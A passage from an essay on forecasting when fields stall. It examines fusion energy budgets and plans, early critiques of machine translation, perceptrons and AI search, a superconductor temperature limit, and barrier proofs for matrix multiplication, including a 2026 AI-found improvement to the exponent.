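By 1985 a forecaster could have ruled out the 1998 reactor, because Congress had provided about half of what Logic III required up to then. It had provided 84% of what Logic II required, but that path needed spending to rise quickly and spending was falling. Records would probably continue for a while, because TFTR, JET and the Japanese machine were all new. The triple product's history gave no date for the plateau, and to predict it a forecaster would have had to foresee that no government would build a successor.

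Two years later, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Starpower* (1987), a study for Congress, estimated that a prototype commercial reactor was at least three decades away. That lower limit has proved correct. The study also said that experiments already built or proposed should resolve most of the main scientific uncertainties within a few years. This forecast failed partly because officials cancelled one of the proposed machines, the Compact Ignition Tokamak, in the early 1990s.

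In 1997 the plateau was much easier to predict. Congress had cut the fusion budget by about a third in 1996, ending plans for a successor to TFTR, and TFTR itself closed in 1997. ITER's partners had a design but had not decided to build it. A forecaster could have predicted with some confidence that no tokamak would beat JET's gain of 0.63 before 2010, and the record lasted at least sixteen years beyond that. As with the chip industry's roadmap, the useful leading indicator was the equipment that people had committed to build. A forecaster could use it without deciding whether money or ideas had run short.

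### The case for money

Supporters of the money explanation point out that the plateau started when governments stopped building bigger machines. Nobody has run a deuterium–tritium tokamak larger than JET, which began operating in 1983. The United States has built no major machine of that kind since TFTR. Dean thought the Compact Ignition Tokamak would probably have reached ignition by 2004.

Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that funding was "sub-critical" for much of the field's history. He says budgets roughly followed the price of oil, and the programme then stagnated for twenty years for lack of investment. He and Dean both have reasons to want larger fusion budgets, but the budget figures support this account.

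The earlier test for a bottleneck, looking at what the last large increase in effort achieved, seems to favour them too, because the US fusion budget grew more than tenfold in the 1970s and the triple product rose enormously. But that money came soon after a new idea. American researchers had made slow progress with several other designs in the 1960s, until Soviet physicists announced much better confinement in the tokamak. The 1970s therefore show what money can do when researchers have a good new design, but not that money would have been enough in the 1990s.

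TFTR is the best evidence that lack of money was not the only problem. Congress approved and paid for it, and in 1981 a House committee expected it to give the first major demonstration of breakeven. It reached just over a quarter of breakeven. Target dates had also been slipping before the cuts. In 1967 officials hoped to show within about ten years that fusion was feasible, and by 1971 they were aiming for 1980 if funding was adequate. In 1974 they moved the target for the demonstration reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s, although the budget was growing.

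### The case for unsolved problems

The physicist John Holdren, who was President Obama's science adviser, has worked on fusion on and off since the 1960s. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), he argues that the problems that remain after breakeven are not much easier than reaching it.

- *Materials.* About 80% of the energy from deuterium–tritium fusion leaves the plasma as fast neutrons. These weaken most structural materials and make most metals radioactive. Operators might have to replace parts so often that the plant could not pay for itself, and the radioactivity would complicate every repair.
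- *Tritium.* There is almost none in nature. A plant would have to make its own by letting the neutrons strike lithium around the plasma, while keeping a radioactive gas from leaking out.
- *Cost.* The fuel is cheap, but as with today's nuclear plants, most of the cost would be the reactor. The studies Holdren worked on found that it would be hard to make fusion electricity cheaper than electricity from ordinary nuclear power.

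He also uses a much stricter measure of breakeven, which compares the electricity a fusion experiment could generate with all the electricity it consumes. JET's 2023 record pulse used about 500 megawatts of electricity and would have generated about 7, so it fell short by a factor of 70. That figure probably overstates the gap, because much of the power went to copper magnets, which a power plant would replace with superconducting ones. The NIF shot that reached a gain of 4.13 fell short by a factor of about 80. NIF can also fire perhaps twice a day, using capsules that cost roughly $10,000 each, whereas a power plant would need about ten shots a second and capsules that cost a few cents.

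Holdren would bet against a successful commercial fusion reactor before 2050. This forecast is testable, although he admits he has not followed the field closely since 2017.

Researchers have hardly been able to test solutions to these problems, so the problems do not show that the field has run out of ideas. The 1976 plan included a $500 million reactor for testing materials and engineering, which the United States never built. In 1997 a presidential panel chaired by Holdren complained that the budget was too small for the United States to play a significant part in an international programme on materials. His later view that fusion's hardest problems remained unsolved is consistent with that complaint. Without the tests, nobody knows whether the materials problem is a conceptual bottleneck or an ordinary engineering problem.

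### When pessimism cuts the budget

Lack of money is harder to separate from lack of ideas because funders respond to forecasts. In 1984 the House Appropriations Committee was concerned by official statements that practical fusion was 40 to 50 years away. In 1989 Congress noted that the date was still receding. Rowberg thinks the realisation that success would take several decades was a turning point, after which Congress stopped mentioning target dates, provided less money and pushed the programme towards basic science.

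A forecast that fusion power is far off can lead to a smaller budget, which delays the next machine and pushes the expected date back further. This can cause a plateau even if the original forecast was too pessimistic. Moore's law may have been a self-fulfilling forecast of progress.

The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed about the cause, saying in 1987 that the cuts had come from a reduced sense of urgency about energy and a growing federal deficit, and that technical progress had been good. Both explanations could be partly right, since a funder that no longer needs fusion urgently is less patient with a distant date for achieving it.

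Budget changes with outside causes can help separate a lack of money from a lack of ideas. The oil crises of the 1970s raised fusion budgets for reasons that had little to do with plasma physics, and progress then sped up. Rowberg attributes the 1996 cut largely to a general wish to reduce federal spending, and large projects closed after it. These cases are strong evidence that money mattered, but there are too few of them to measure how much. The same difficulty applies to the cuts in AI funding in the late 1980s.

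### The shrinking distance to fusion

People have joked for decades that fusion is always 30 years away. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy*, checked this against 45 publications from 1986 to 2022. They recorded each publication's forecast of the years remaining until either a first plant supplied the grid or fusion reached the commercial market, then fitted trends to these forecasts.

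If the expected date of a first plant held steady, the distance to it would shrink by one year every year. In the straight-line fits, the distance shrank by only about a quarter of a year per year, so the expected date moved back by about nine months a year. Neither straight-line trend was statistically significant (p = 0.21 for a first plant and 0.17 for commercial use).

A curved fit described the data better. It put a first plant 19.3 years away in 1993 (arriving in about 2012), 28.3 years away in 2003 (about 2031), 27.8 in 2013 (about 2041) and 17.8 in 2023 (about 2041). The forecasters of 1993 were wrong, and those of the next decade were much more cautious. The expected date stayed still only between 2013 and 2023, as we would expect if the field were keeping to its schedule.

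That result is weaker than it looks because the review counted jokes as forecasts. About a dozen of the 45 entries repeat the saying that fusion is always some number of years away, including one from a book written to dispel it. The number in the saying fell from 50 in 1996–2011 to 40 in 2014–2015 and 30 in 2018–2021, which accounts for part of the apparent progress.

Many of the most recent forecasts repeat the targets of private companies, which need investors. Takeda also co-founded Kyoto Fusioneering, which develops equipment for fusion plants. This doesn't make the calculations wrong, but it is a reason to be cautious about the paper's conclusion that progress is accelerating. Even an unbiased review would measure only opinion, and researchers may expect fusion sooner because a machine is working better or because somebody has promised them money.

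### Judging progress against a plan

When a plan covers several budgets, we can compare fusion researchers' progress with what the plan expected for the money they received. This is a fairer test than whether they met the 1998 date. Missing that date does not count against them, because it depended on funding they never got.

The programme received $4.5 billion between 1978 and 1998. Logic III would have spent that much by about 1985 and Logic II by 1988. At that point, Logic III would have had an ignition test reactor or a prototype power reactor just finishing, and Logic II would have paid for about nine-tenths of such a machine. The United States had actually built TFTR, which fell short of breakeven, and had no successor to it. By this measure, the programme was roughly one major machine behind, a much smaller failure than missing a power plant.

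But this assumes that money buys the same progress whenever it arrives. In Logic III, $9 billion of the $15.5 billion went on operating costs such as staff and running experiments. A programme that receives less than a third of the planned money may spend nearly all of it on operating costs and never afford the next machine. The planners expected this, which is why they warned that a reactor might never come from Logic I. Sceptics would also forecast no reactor on a low budget, so only a period of generous funding could show who was right.

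The plan's cost estimates were also guesses by people who wanted the programme to go ahead. If a machine costs three times its estimate, supporters can say the programme lacked money, while sceptics can take the overrun as proof that the problem was harder than anyone thought.

Counting only American money is another weakness. The planners estimated that the United States made up about a third of the world's fusion effort in 1976, and by 2000 Europe and Japan were each spending considerably more than it was. Very roughly, world spending from 1978 to 1998 may have matched the whole cost of Logic III, although several countries spent it on separate programmes with similar machines. The planners assumed that foreign work would continue alongside their own, so the two totals are not strictly comparable. Still, it is hard to explain a worldwide plateau by US funding decisions alone.

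SPARC should give a better test of the physics, because investors have paid for a machine that designers expect to pass breakeven. If it falls well short, as TFTR did, the case for a missing idea will be stronger. If it succeeds, confinement was probably not a conceptual bottleneck, though the success will be partly due to magnets that nobody could have built at that size in the 1990s. Either way, we will learn little from SPARC about whether materials can survive years of neutrons or whether a plant can make enough tritium.

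## Arguments that an approach has reached its limit: early AI

Sometimes a critic names a specific obstacle and argues that a field's present approach cannot get past it. The argument is based on the ideas themselves, so a critic can make it long before any measure shows a plateau. It usually combines a claim about the method ("programs built this way cannot do X") with a forecast about the field ("nobody will do X for a long time"). The forecast depends on the further assumption that nobody will soon find another method. Between 1960 and 1973, critics of artificial intelligence issued four famous warnings of this kind, and their claims about methods have held up much better than their forecasts.

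### The box in the pen

Machine translation was one of the first ambitious uses of computers. By the end of 1958, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full time, at a cost of about $3 million that year, according to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). Their programs combined a bilingual dictionary with rules of grammar. Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who had been one of the field's first researchers, visited nearly all the American groups in 1958 and concluded that their usual goal, translation as good as a professional's with no human editor, was out of reach.

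Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, based his argument on a story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Dictionaries and grammars do not contain this kind of information.

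Many researchers expected context to settle such cases. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver argued that anyone who looked at enough words on either side of an ambiguous word could decide its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already know about the world. A program could process the whole story and still have no information about the sizes of boxes.

Colleagues asked why they could not give a machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know an unlimited number of facts because they infer most of them on the spot. Someone who sees eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. He added that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

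He also explained why early progress had misled people. A program might cut the possible English versions of a 20-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about 80, which would look like most of the work. But the four hard words would still have three possible translations each (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). He expected the last fifth of the job to take many times the effort of the rest.

The absence of any proposal supported Bar-Hillel's claim about existing programs, but not his further claims that no "imaginable" program could choose the right meaning of "pen" and that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable "altogether". His survey also contains a more careful claim, that only machines that learn could ever translate consistently well.

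### ALPAC's comparison

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the agencies that funded American research on machine translation. Its members included two former machine translation researchers who had become disillusioned. One of them, Oettinger (1963), had already agreed with the main points of Bar-Hillel's critique.

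ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) dealt mainly with the quality and cost of machine translation. In one test, readers of unedited machine translations of Russian physics texts were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editing narrowed the gap but removed the saving, since the Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation and outside translators charged $33. Another government service charged $16 per 1,000 English words for translations that science editors tended to rate higher. There was also no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the Washington employment office, and no employer there had asked for a full-time one.

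The most useful evidence for a forecaster was ALPAC's comparison of old and new output. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program with a vocabulary of 250 words on a few dozen chosen sentences, producing lines such as "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil." Ten years later, the Air Force's system translated an article on space biology and turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". The Russian words for cell and tissue can also mean cage and fabric, the same kind of ambiguity as in the English word "pen". ALPAC noted that the earlier samples were more readable.

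The historian John Hutchins objects to this comparison in *ALPAC* (1996) because the 1954 program only had to handle sentences prepared for it, whereas the later systems, two of them still experimental, worked on unprepared text. The comparison was unfair to the later researchers, but it showed how badly quality fell when the vocabulary grew from a few hundred words to that of a whole science.

ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and recommended funding linguistics and aids to human translators. Victor Yngve, who had led machine translation research at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation would come someday but that nobody could guess when.

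### What a perceptron cannot compute

Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, in the late 1950s. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Rosenblatt had a procedure for learning the weights from examples, and hoped such machines would one day translate languages.

In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that some simple tasks are beyond a single layer of this kind. The standard illustration is "exclusive or", where the machine should switch on if one of two inputs is on, but not both. With weights a and b and threshold t, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

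- neither input on: 0 ≤ t
- only the first on: a > t
- only the second on: b > t
- both on: a + b ≤ t

The second and third conditions make a + b greater than 2t. Since t is at least zero, 2t is at least t, so a + b must exceed t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find them.

Rosenblatt's machines also had fixed detectors, each connected to part of an image, whose outputs fed into the final sum. Minsky and Papert showed that such a machine can tell whether the number of lit points is odd only if at least one detector is connected to every point. That detector needs 100 connections on a 10 by 10 grid and 10,000 on a 100 by 100 grid, which defeats the original purpose of combining many small, local observations.

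A second layer of adjustable units solves the problem. One unit can detect whether at least one input is on, another can detect whether both are on, and the output subtracts the second signal from the first. Researchers knew this in 1969 but had no good way to train the extra layer. Minsky and Papert gave their "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile". They presented this as a question for research, separate from their theorems.

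### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research and asked for an outsider's opinion. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, wrote *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972) after two months of reading and discussion. He approved of research on practical automation and on models of the brain. He was much harsher about the work between them, which he called "building robots". It included programs that played games, stacked toy blocks or solved puzzles, written in the hope of finding general principles of intelligence.

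Lighthill blamed many of the disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion". When a program solves a problem by trying possibilities, the number of combinations multiplies at every step. A chess position typically allows about 35 moves, so looking ahead ten moves (five by each side) means considering about 35¹⁰, or 3 million billion, lines of play. A computer a thousand times faster could search only about two moves further in the same time.

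As evidence, he noted that programs did well only when their authors built in a lot of human knowledge about the particular problem, as with a program that inferred chemical structures from laboratory data. After 25 years of work, chess programs played at the level of county club players. He admired Terry Winograd's program, which answered questions and followed orders in English about blocks on a table. But even this slow conversation required a large computer, and he thought the explosion would prevent the method from being extended to a much wider subject.

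He forecast that over the next 25 years AI would split up, with its useful parts joining engineering, psychology and neurobiology, while general-purpose robot-building would lose prestige and then funding. He also reported a common view that general systems able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge were not a realistic prospect for the twentieth century.

### The replies

The council published the survey with four commentaries as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham largely agreed with the survey. Donald Michie, who had founded the main British AI group at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading American researchers for their views, although his list of sources included their names.

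The psychologist Stuart Sutherland answered Lighthill's technical argument. AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, he wrote, and had developed heuristics, rules for searching only the promising possibilities. He thought it was an open question whether heuristics could cope with very large bodies of knowledge, and that Lighthill's pessimism was close to "an act of faith". But he conceded that nobody yet saw how to make a program create its own heuristics.

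John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", also wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the field had recognised the combinatorial explosion "from the beginning". He admitted that some colleagues had briefly expected too much of general methods, and that a few had published predictions for specific dates that proved wrong.

These replies show that the obstacle was already known, but not that anyone could get past it. Both sides agreed that programs lacked a way to acquire the knowledge people were putting in by hand. They disagreed about how soon someone would find one.

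McCarthy also proposed a bottleneck. He thought that master-level chess would probably require programs that could represent patterns of play. He had bet £250 that a program would beat the chess master David Levy by 1978, and he lost. But he was wrong about the bottleneck, because in 1983 a machine called Belle reached master level mainly by searching deeper on special hardware. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the choice, can cut a ten-move search from 3 million billion lines to about 100 million. The number of lines still grows exponentially with search depth, but computer speed also grew exponentially over time.

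### What removed the obstacles

| Warning | Claim about the method | Forecast about the field | What removed the obstacle | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Right about dictionaries and grammar rules | Right for decades, wrong about "altogether" | Neural translation, from about 2016 | 56 |
| ALPAC, 1966 | Right about quality and cost | Right about general text, too gloomy about rough or specialised translation | Neural translation, from about 2016 | 50 |
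| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Proved | Wrong about networks with more layers | Multi-layer training, 1986 | 17 |
| Lighthill, 1972 | Right about unguided search | Mostly right to 2000, wrong on some tasks | Learned search, 2016 | 44 |

In the late 1980s, machine translation researchers at IBM began using large collections of translated text to estimate which words and phrases correspond. Prószéky's *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report* describes how such collections transformed the field in the 1990s. Bar-Hillel had warned colleagues against overrating statistics, so he had misjudged where progress would come from. But statistical systems relied mostly on a few neighbouring words, which left the obstacle he had identified largely in place. Google switched its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and the large language models that followed handle the pen sentence easily.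 These networks learned enough from text that nobody had to write the universal encyclopedia he had thought necessary.

ALPAC was too pessimistic about machine translation for readers with more limited needs. The US Air Force began using Systran to translate Russian in 1970, and from 1977 a Canadian program translated weather bulletins, which have a small vocabulary. Neither system needed the knowledge of the world that computers lacked.

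Researchers had lacked a method for training networks with several layers. Backpropagation works backwards from the output error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, then adjusts all the weights slightly. Paul Werbos described it in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. Networks with several layers did not dominate AI until after 2012, when much larger data sets and faster chips were available.

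Lighthill's general expectation held for the period he forecast, since nobody had built a general-purpose system by 2000, but he was wrong about some particular tasks. He had called the recognition of handwritten characters "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read cheques. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in May 1997, almost 25 years after Lighthill finished his survey. Deep Blue's kind of search worked poorly for Go, which has about 250 possible moves per turn. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, using networks that had learned from games which moves to examine and which positions were good. Sutherland had said that this ability to create heuristics was missing.

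The progress in every row of the table came from multi-layer training. The four forecasts therefore had much the same weakness, and counting them as four independent tests would exaggerate how much we can learn from them about such arguments.

### Did the critics cause the first AI winter?

The first AI winter usually means the period from about 1974 to 1980, when money for AI research was scarce. A second followed the boom of the 1980s. Cuts to machine translation funding came before both, and many people blame ALPAC for them.

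ALPAC's own figures show that the decline had already begun. Air Force spending on machine translation fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, and after one large year in 1964 it fell back to $680,000 in 1965. Hutchins lists projects at the University of Washington, Michigan and Harvard that ended between 1962 and 1964, and says that the Georgetown project got no more money after 1963. Still, Hutchins (2014) says that the committee's verdict virtually ended American research on machine translation for over a decade, while work continued in Canada, France and Germany. With the report, the academy printed a letter from Harvey Brooks, who chaired its Committee on Science and Public Policy. Brooks quoted a statement by ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, recommending $2.5 to $3 million a year for research on computers and language, and explained that Pierce had been asked for it because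 of a fear that the report might end support for that research too.

The effect of *Perceptrons* is harder to judge, because interest had already been moving towards programs that manipulate symbols. The book gave funders a respectable reason to ignore neural networks.

Lighthill's influence is clearest in Britain. According to the introduction to an online edition of Lighthill and colleagues, his survey provoked a "massive loss of confidence in AI" that lasted almost a decade, and the next major British programme followed a review in 1982. He had forecast that general AI research would lose prestige and funding, and he gave this forecast to the body that funded the research. The forecast's success in Britain is therefore poor evidence that he had judged the field correctly.

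In the United States the cuts had other causes. A 1969 law required the Defense Department to pay only for research with a direct military purpose, and its research agency, DARPA, was disappointed with particular projects, including one on speech. American researchers would probably have lost much of their funding even without Lighthill's report. The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that the field shrank at all. Membership in the main American professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. The AI winter was a fall in funding for the largest laboratories, so it is weak evidence of a stall in research.

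### A temperature limit for superconductors

Physicists had a similar experience with superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. In the theory that John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published in 1957, vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs, and heat breaks the pairs up. In 1968 William McMillan of Bell Laboratories used the theory to estimate the highest possible temperature. In simplified form, his formula is:

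T ∝ ω × e^(−(1+λ)/λ)

Here ω is the typical frequency of the vibrations, and λ is the strength of their effect on the electrons. A larger λ raises the temperature if ω stays the same, but McMillan found that in related materials ω falls as 1/√λ. The formula then gives a maximum temperature at λ = 2. Doubling λ from 1 to 2 raises the temperature by about 17%, and doubling λ again lowers the temperature by 9%. For the most promising family of compounds, he put the ceiling at about 40 kelvin (−233 °C), and many physicists came to expect a limit of 30 to 40 kelvin.

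For years this forecast looked accurate. The record temperature for superconductivity reached 23 kelvin in 1973 and stayed there for 13 years. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at around 30 kelvin in a copper oxide, a type of material that few specialists had considered. Within a year, other researchers reached 93 kelvin in a related compound. Physicists still argue about what pairs the electrons in copper oxides, but most think vibrations are not the main cause.

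The limit was wrong even for pairing by vibrations. In 1975 Philip Allen and Robert Dynes showed that McMillan's formula becomes inaccurate when λ is large and that the full theory has no such maximum. In 2015 experimenters found superconductivity at about 203 kelvin in a compound of hydrogen and sulphur under very high pressure, and vibrations seem to be the cause. A forecaster who read Allen and Dynes could have rejected the limit eleven years before Bednorz and Müller's discovery, while still expecting slow progress with the usual materials.

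### What made the sound arguments sound

The arguments that held up were based on a mechanism and on evidence that the problem worsened with scale. The detector in Minsky and Papert's argument had to grow with the image, and the searches Lighthill described grew exponentially with depth. Bar-Hillel described a mechanism but lacked this evidence, and admitted he had no idea how often sentences like the one about the pen occur. ALPAC's samples provided some of this evidence six years later.

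By this standard, a forecaster could have doubted McCarthy's claim about chess. He named an ability that programs lacked, but programs were getting stronger as they searched deeper. Around 1980 Ken Thompson, one of Belle's builders, played the machine against itself at different depths and found that each extra move of lookahead brought a large gain in strength, as one would expect of a method that still had room to improve. McMillan gave a mechanism and a calculation, but the maximum he predicted lay at stronger coupling than the data he had used to fit his formula, so he had no evidence that the effect turned downwards there.

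The test is probably less reliable than these cases suggest, because people remember the warnings that were followed by a long stall or a dramatic reversal. Nobody has counted the well-argued warnings about limits that researchers overcame within a year or two.

A named mechanism also helps forecasters see what kind of change would remove the obstacle. Bar-Hillel wrote that translation would need machines that learn, and Sutherland wrote that search would need programs that make their own heuristics. A forecaster could have predicted little progress from hand-written rules and followed machine learning research for signs that the forecast would soon stop holding. The forecaster would still have found it hard to estimate how long this would take, since the obstacles in the table lasted between 17 and 56 years.

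## Proofs that a method cannot go further: matrix multiplication

Researchers can sometimes prove that a method has a limit, as Minsky and Papert did for the single-layer perceptron. Computer scientists call such a theorem a barrier. It shows that no algorithm of a certain kind can do better than a given bound. A barrier is the strongest evidence of a conceptual bottleneck that a forecaster can have, but it applies only to the kind of algorithm it describes.

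Matrix multiplication is a good test of barrier proofs because a single number measures progress and the question now has a final answer. From 2014 onwards, researchers proved that the dominant method could improve the record only slightly further. In 2026 an OpenAI model found a different method that improved the record about 28 times as much as all earlier work since 1990 combined.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

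A matrix is a grid of numbers. When we multiply two matrices, each with n rows and n columns, each entry of the result is a sum of n products. The result has n² entries, so the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that an algorithm's number of steps can approach for very large matrices. It cannot be below 2, because any algorithm has to write down n² entries.

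In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 grids, A and B, with seven multiplications instead of eight. The top-right entry of the answer is A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂. Strassen's method computes it as

A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂) + (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂

The unwanted A₁₁B₂₂ cancels. This entry still takes two multiplications, but the method reuses both products in other entries, so seven products are enough for all four.

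The trick also works when the entries are themselves blocks of numbers. An algorithm can split a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix into four blocks, then keep splitting each block in the same way, for ten rounds in total. It then needs 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) multiplications instead of 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion). For n × n matrices, it needs about n^2.81 multiplications, since log₂ 7 is about 2.81. The extra additions do not change the exponent.

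| Year | Result | Exponent below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1969 | Strassen's seven products | 2.81 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.55 |
| 1987 | Strassen's laser method | 2.479 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 |
| 2010 | Stothers | 2.3730 |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.3728639 |
| 2020 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2.3728596 |
| 2024 | Alman, Duan and colleagues | 2.371339 |
| 2026 | Last record from the laser method | 2.371177 |

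The best known upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent fell by 0.43 between 1969 and 1990. It fell by 0.004 in the next 36 years and did not change during the first twenty of them.

### How the laser method works

The laser method starts from a calculation that is unusually cheap. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, describes the one that Strassen used in 1987. Take two numbers, a and b, and two lists of q numbers, c and d. We want the q sums a·dᵢ + cᵢ·b, which would normally take 2q multiplications. Choose a very small number ε and multiply out:

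(a + εcᵢ)(b + εdᵢ) = ab + ε(a·dᵢ + cᵢ·b) + ε²cᵢdᵢ

Subtracting ab and dividing by ε leaves the sum we want, plus a tiny error. With a = 2, b = 3, c = 5, d = 7 and ε = 0.001, the result is 29.035 and the true sum is 29. This takes one multiplication for each of the q sums and one for ab, or q + 1 in total. Mathematicians can remove the error with extra work that does not affect the exponent.

These sums look like a matrix product, with the row (a, b) multiplying a grid whose two rows are d and c. If they were one, the exponent would be at most 3 log(q + 1) / log(2q), which is 2.321 for q = 3. But a is on the left of its product and b is on the right. The order doesn't matter for ordinary numbers, but it does for blocks, which a and b become when the algorithm splits a large grid. So the calculation contains two small matrix products that share their outputs but do not combine into one larger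 product.

Strassen got around this by combining many copies of the calculation and setting some of the variables to zero, so that the remaining products no longer overlapped. Arnold Schönhage's theorem converts a set of separate products into an exponent. Setting variables to zero discards part of what the calculation could do, so Strassen got an exponent of 2.479 instead of 2.321.

Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd began with a richer calculation and found that treating copies of it in pairs merged some of the surviving pieces into larger products, which lowered the exponent to 2.3755. Later researchers used computers to analyse larger groups of copies. Groups of four gave 2.3730, groups of eight 2.3728642, groups of sixteen 2.3728640 and groups of thirty-two 2.3728639. Each doubling required far more computation and lowered the exponent less, a sign of a bottleneck also seen in drug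 discovery.

### The limits proved in 2014

Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall (2014), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, turned this pattern into theorems. They defined a more generous version of the laser method, which could do everything the existing versions did, and calculated the best exponent it could possibly give. They also proved that a limit for groups of one size holds for all larger groups. Their figures for the calculation that most record-holders used were:

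| Copies in a group | Exponent reached | Limit for groups this large or larger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.3935 | 2.3078 |
| 2 | 2.3756 | 2.3349 |
| 4 | 2.3730 | 2.3659 |
| 8 | 2.3729 | 2.3723 |
| 16 | 2.3729 | 2.3725 |

They therefore proved that repeatedly doubling the groups in the established way could never reach 2.3725, and that using groups of any size and merging the pieces in any way their framework allowed could never reach 2.3078.

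The later laser-method records went below 2.3725 because researchers changed the procedure in ways the narrower theorem did not cover, but none came near 2.3078.

Other researchers then proved barriers for much broader methods. Matthias Christandl, Péter Vrana and Jeroen Zuiddam found one that applies to every way of using a fixed starting calculation. Suppose that, over many copies, the calculation costs r multiplications per copy, and that we can recover s independent multiplications per copy from it. No exponent derived from it can be below

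2 × log r / log s

If s is smaller than r, the conversion loses something for good, and the exponent cannot reach 2.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2020), in *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication*, reviewed these barriers, including some of their own, and concluded that "only modest improvements can be expected" from similar techniques. They added that the barriers were very specific to the starting calculations each one covered. The simplest version of Coppersmith and Winograd's calculation, for instance, might still allow an exponent of 2.239. But the laser method did worst on that version, giving an exponent of about 2.63, so researchers had little practical reason to work on it.

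### The new method

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI published three papers on the exponent ω, written mainly by an unreleased model. One used a more elaborate laser method and improved the record only slightly. Another, in late September, lowered the bound to 2.258 using the simplest version of Coppersmith and Winograd's calculation. The third, on 2 October, proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25.

Li traces the gain to one idea, which he calls the untwisting lemma. Suppose a calculation contains q matrix products of the same size that share their outputs but use them in different arrangements, as in Strassen's example. The lemma converts 2q copies of this calculation into q separate copies of a single product that is q times larger. This loses half the copies, but the loss becomes negligible when the calculation is very large.

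The conversion relies on multiplying polynomials. The coefficient of t⁵ in a product combines every pair of terms whose powers add up to 5. Giving the overlapping products different powers of t therefore puts them in separate coefficients, where they no longer interfere.

Applying the untwisting lemma to Strassen's 1987 calculation immediately gives 2.321, better than anything the laser method produced in the following 39 years. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same number by a different method. The stall fits the definition of a conceptual bottleneck unusually well, because Strassen's calculation had been available all along and decades of work on richer calculations had not made up for the missing idea.

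To get from 2.321 to 9/4, OpenAI's model replaced the starting calculation with polynomial multiplication itself. Two polynomials with a coefficients each need only 2a − 1 multiplications, because we can evaluate both at 2a − 1 points, multiply the values, and work out the answer from those. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, show that 18 of these calculations, nested inside one another, are enough to multiply matrices of size a⁸ × a⁸, apart from factors that do not affect the exponent. So

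a^(8ω) ≤ (2a − 1)¹⁸

For very large a the factor of 2 stops mattering, which leaves 8ω ≤ 18, or ω ≤ 9/4.

*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs an algorithm, which OpenAI's proof did not. Suppose we need to multiply a polynomial A by each of c + 1 polynomials P₁, P₂, and so on. Pass instead multiplies A by the c differences Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁, where z is the polynomials' variable. When we multiply the results by suitable powers of z and add them, the middle terms cancel. This leaves A times the first P at the low powers and A times the last P at the high powers, with a gap of zeros between them. We can read off both products and then recover the others one by one.

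The gap has room for part of one more product, so c multiplications yield c + 2 results, at the price of slightly longer inputs. Repeating the trick gives exponents as close as we like to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

This is about 2.367 for c = 10, which is below the laser method's best result, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. The algorithm has no practical use because its hidden constants are enormous.

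### How it got past the barriers

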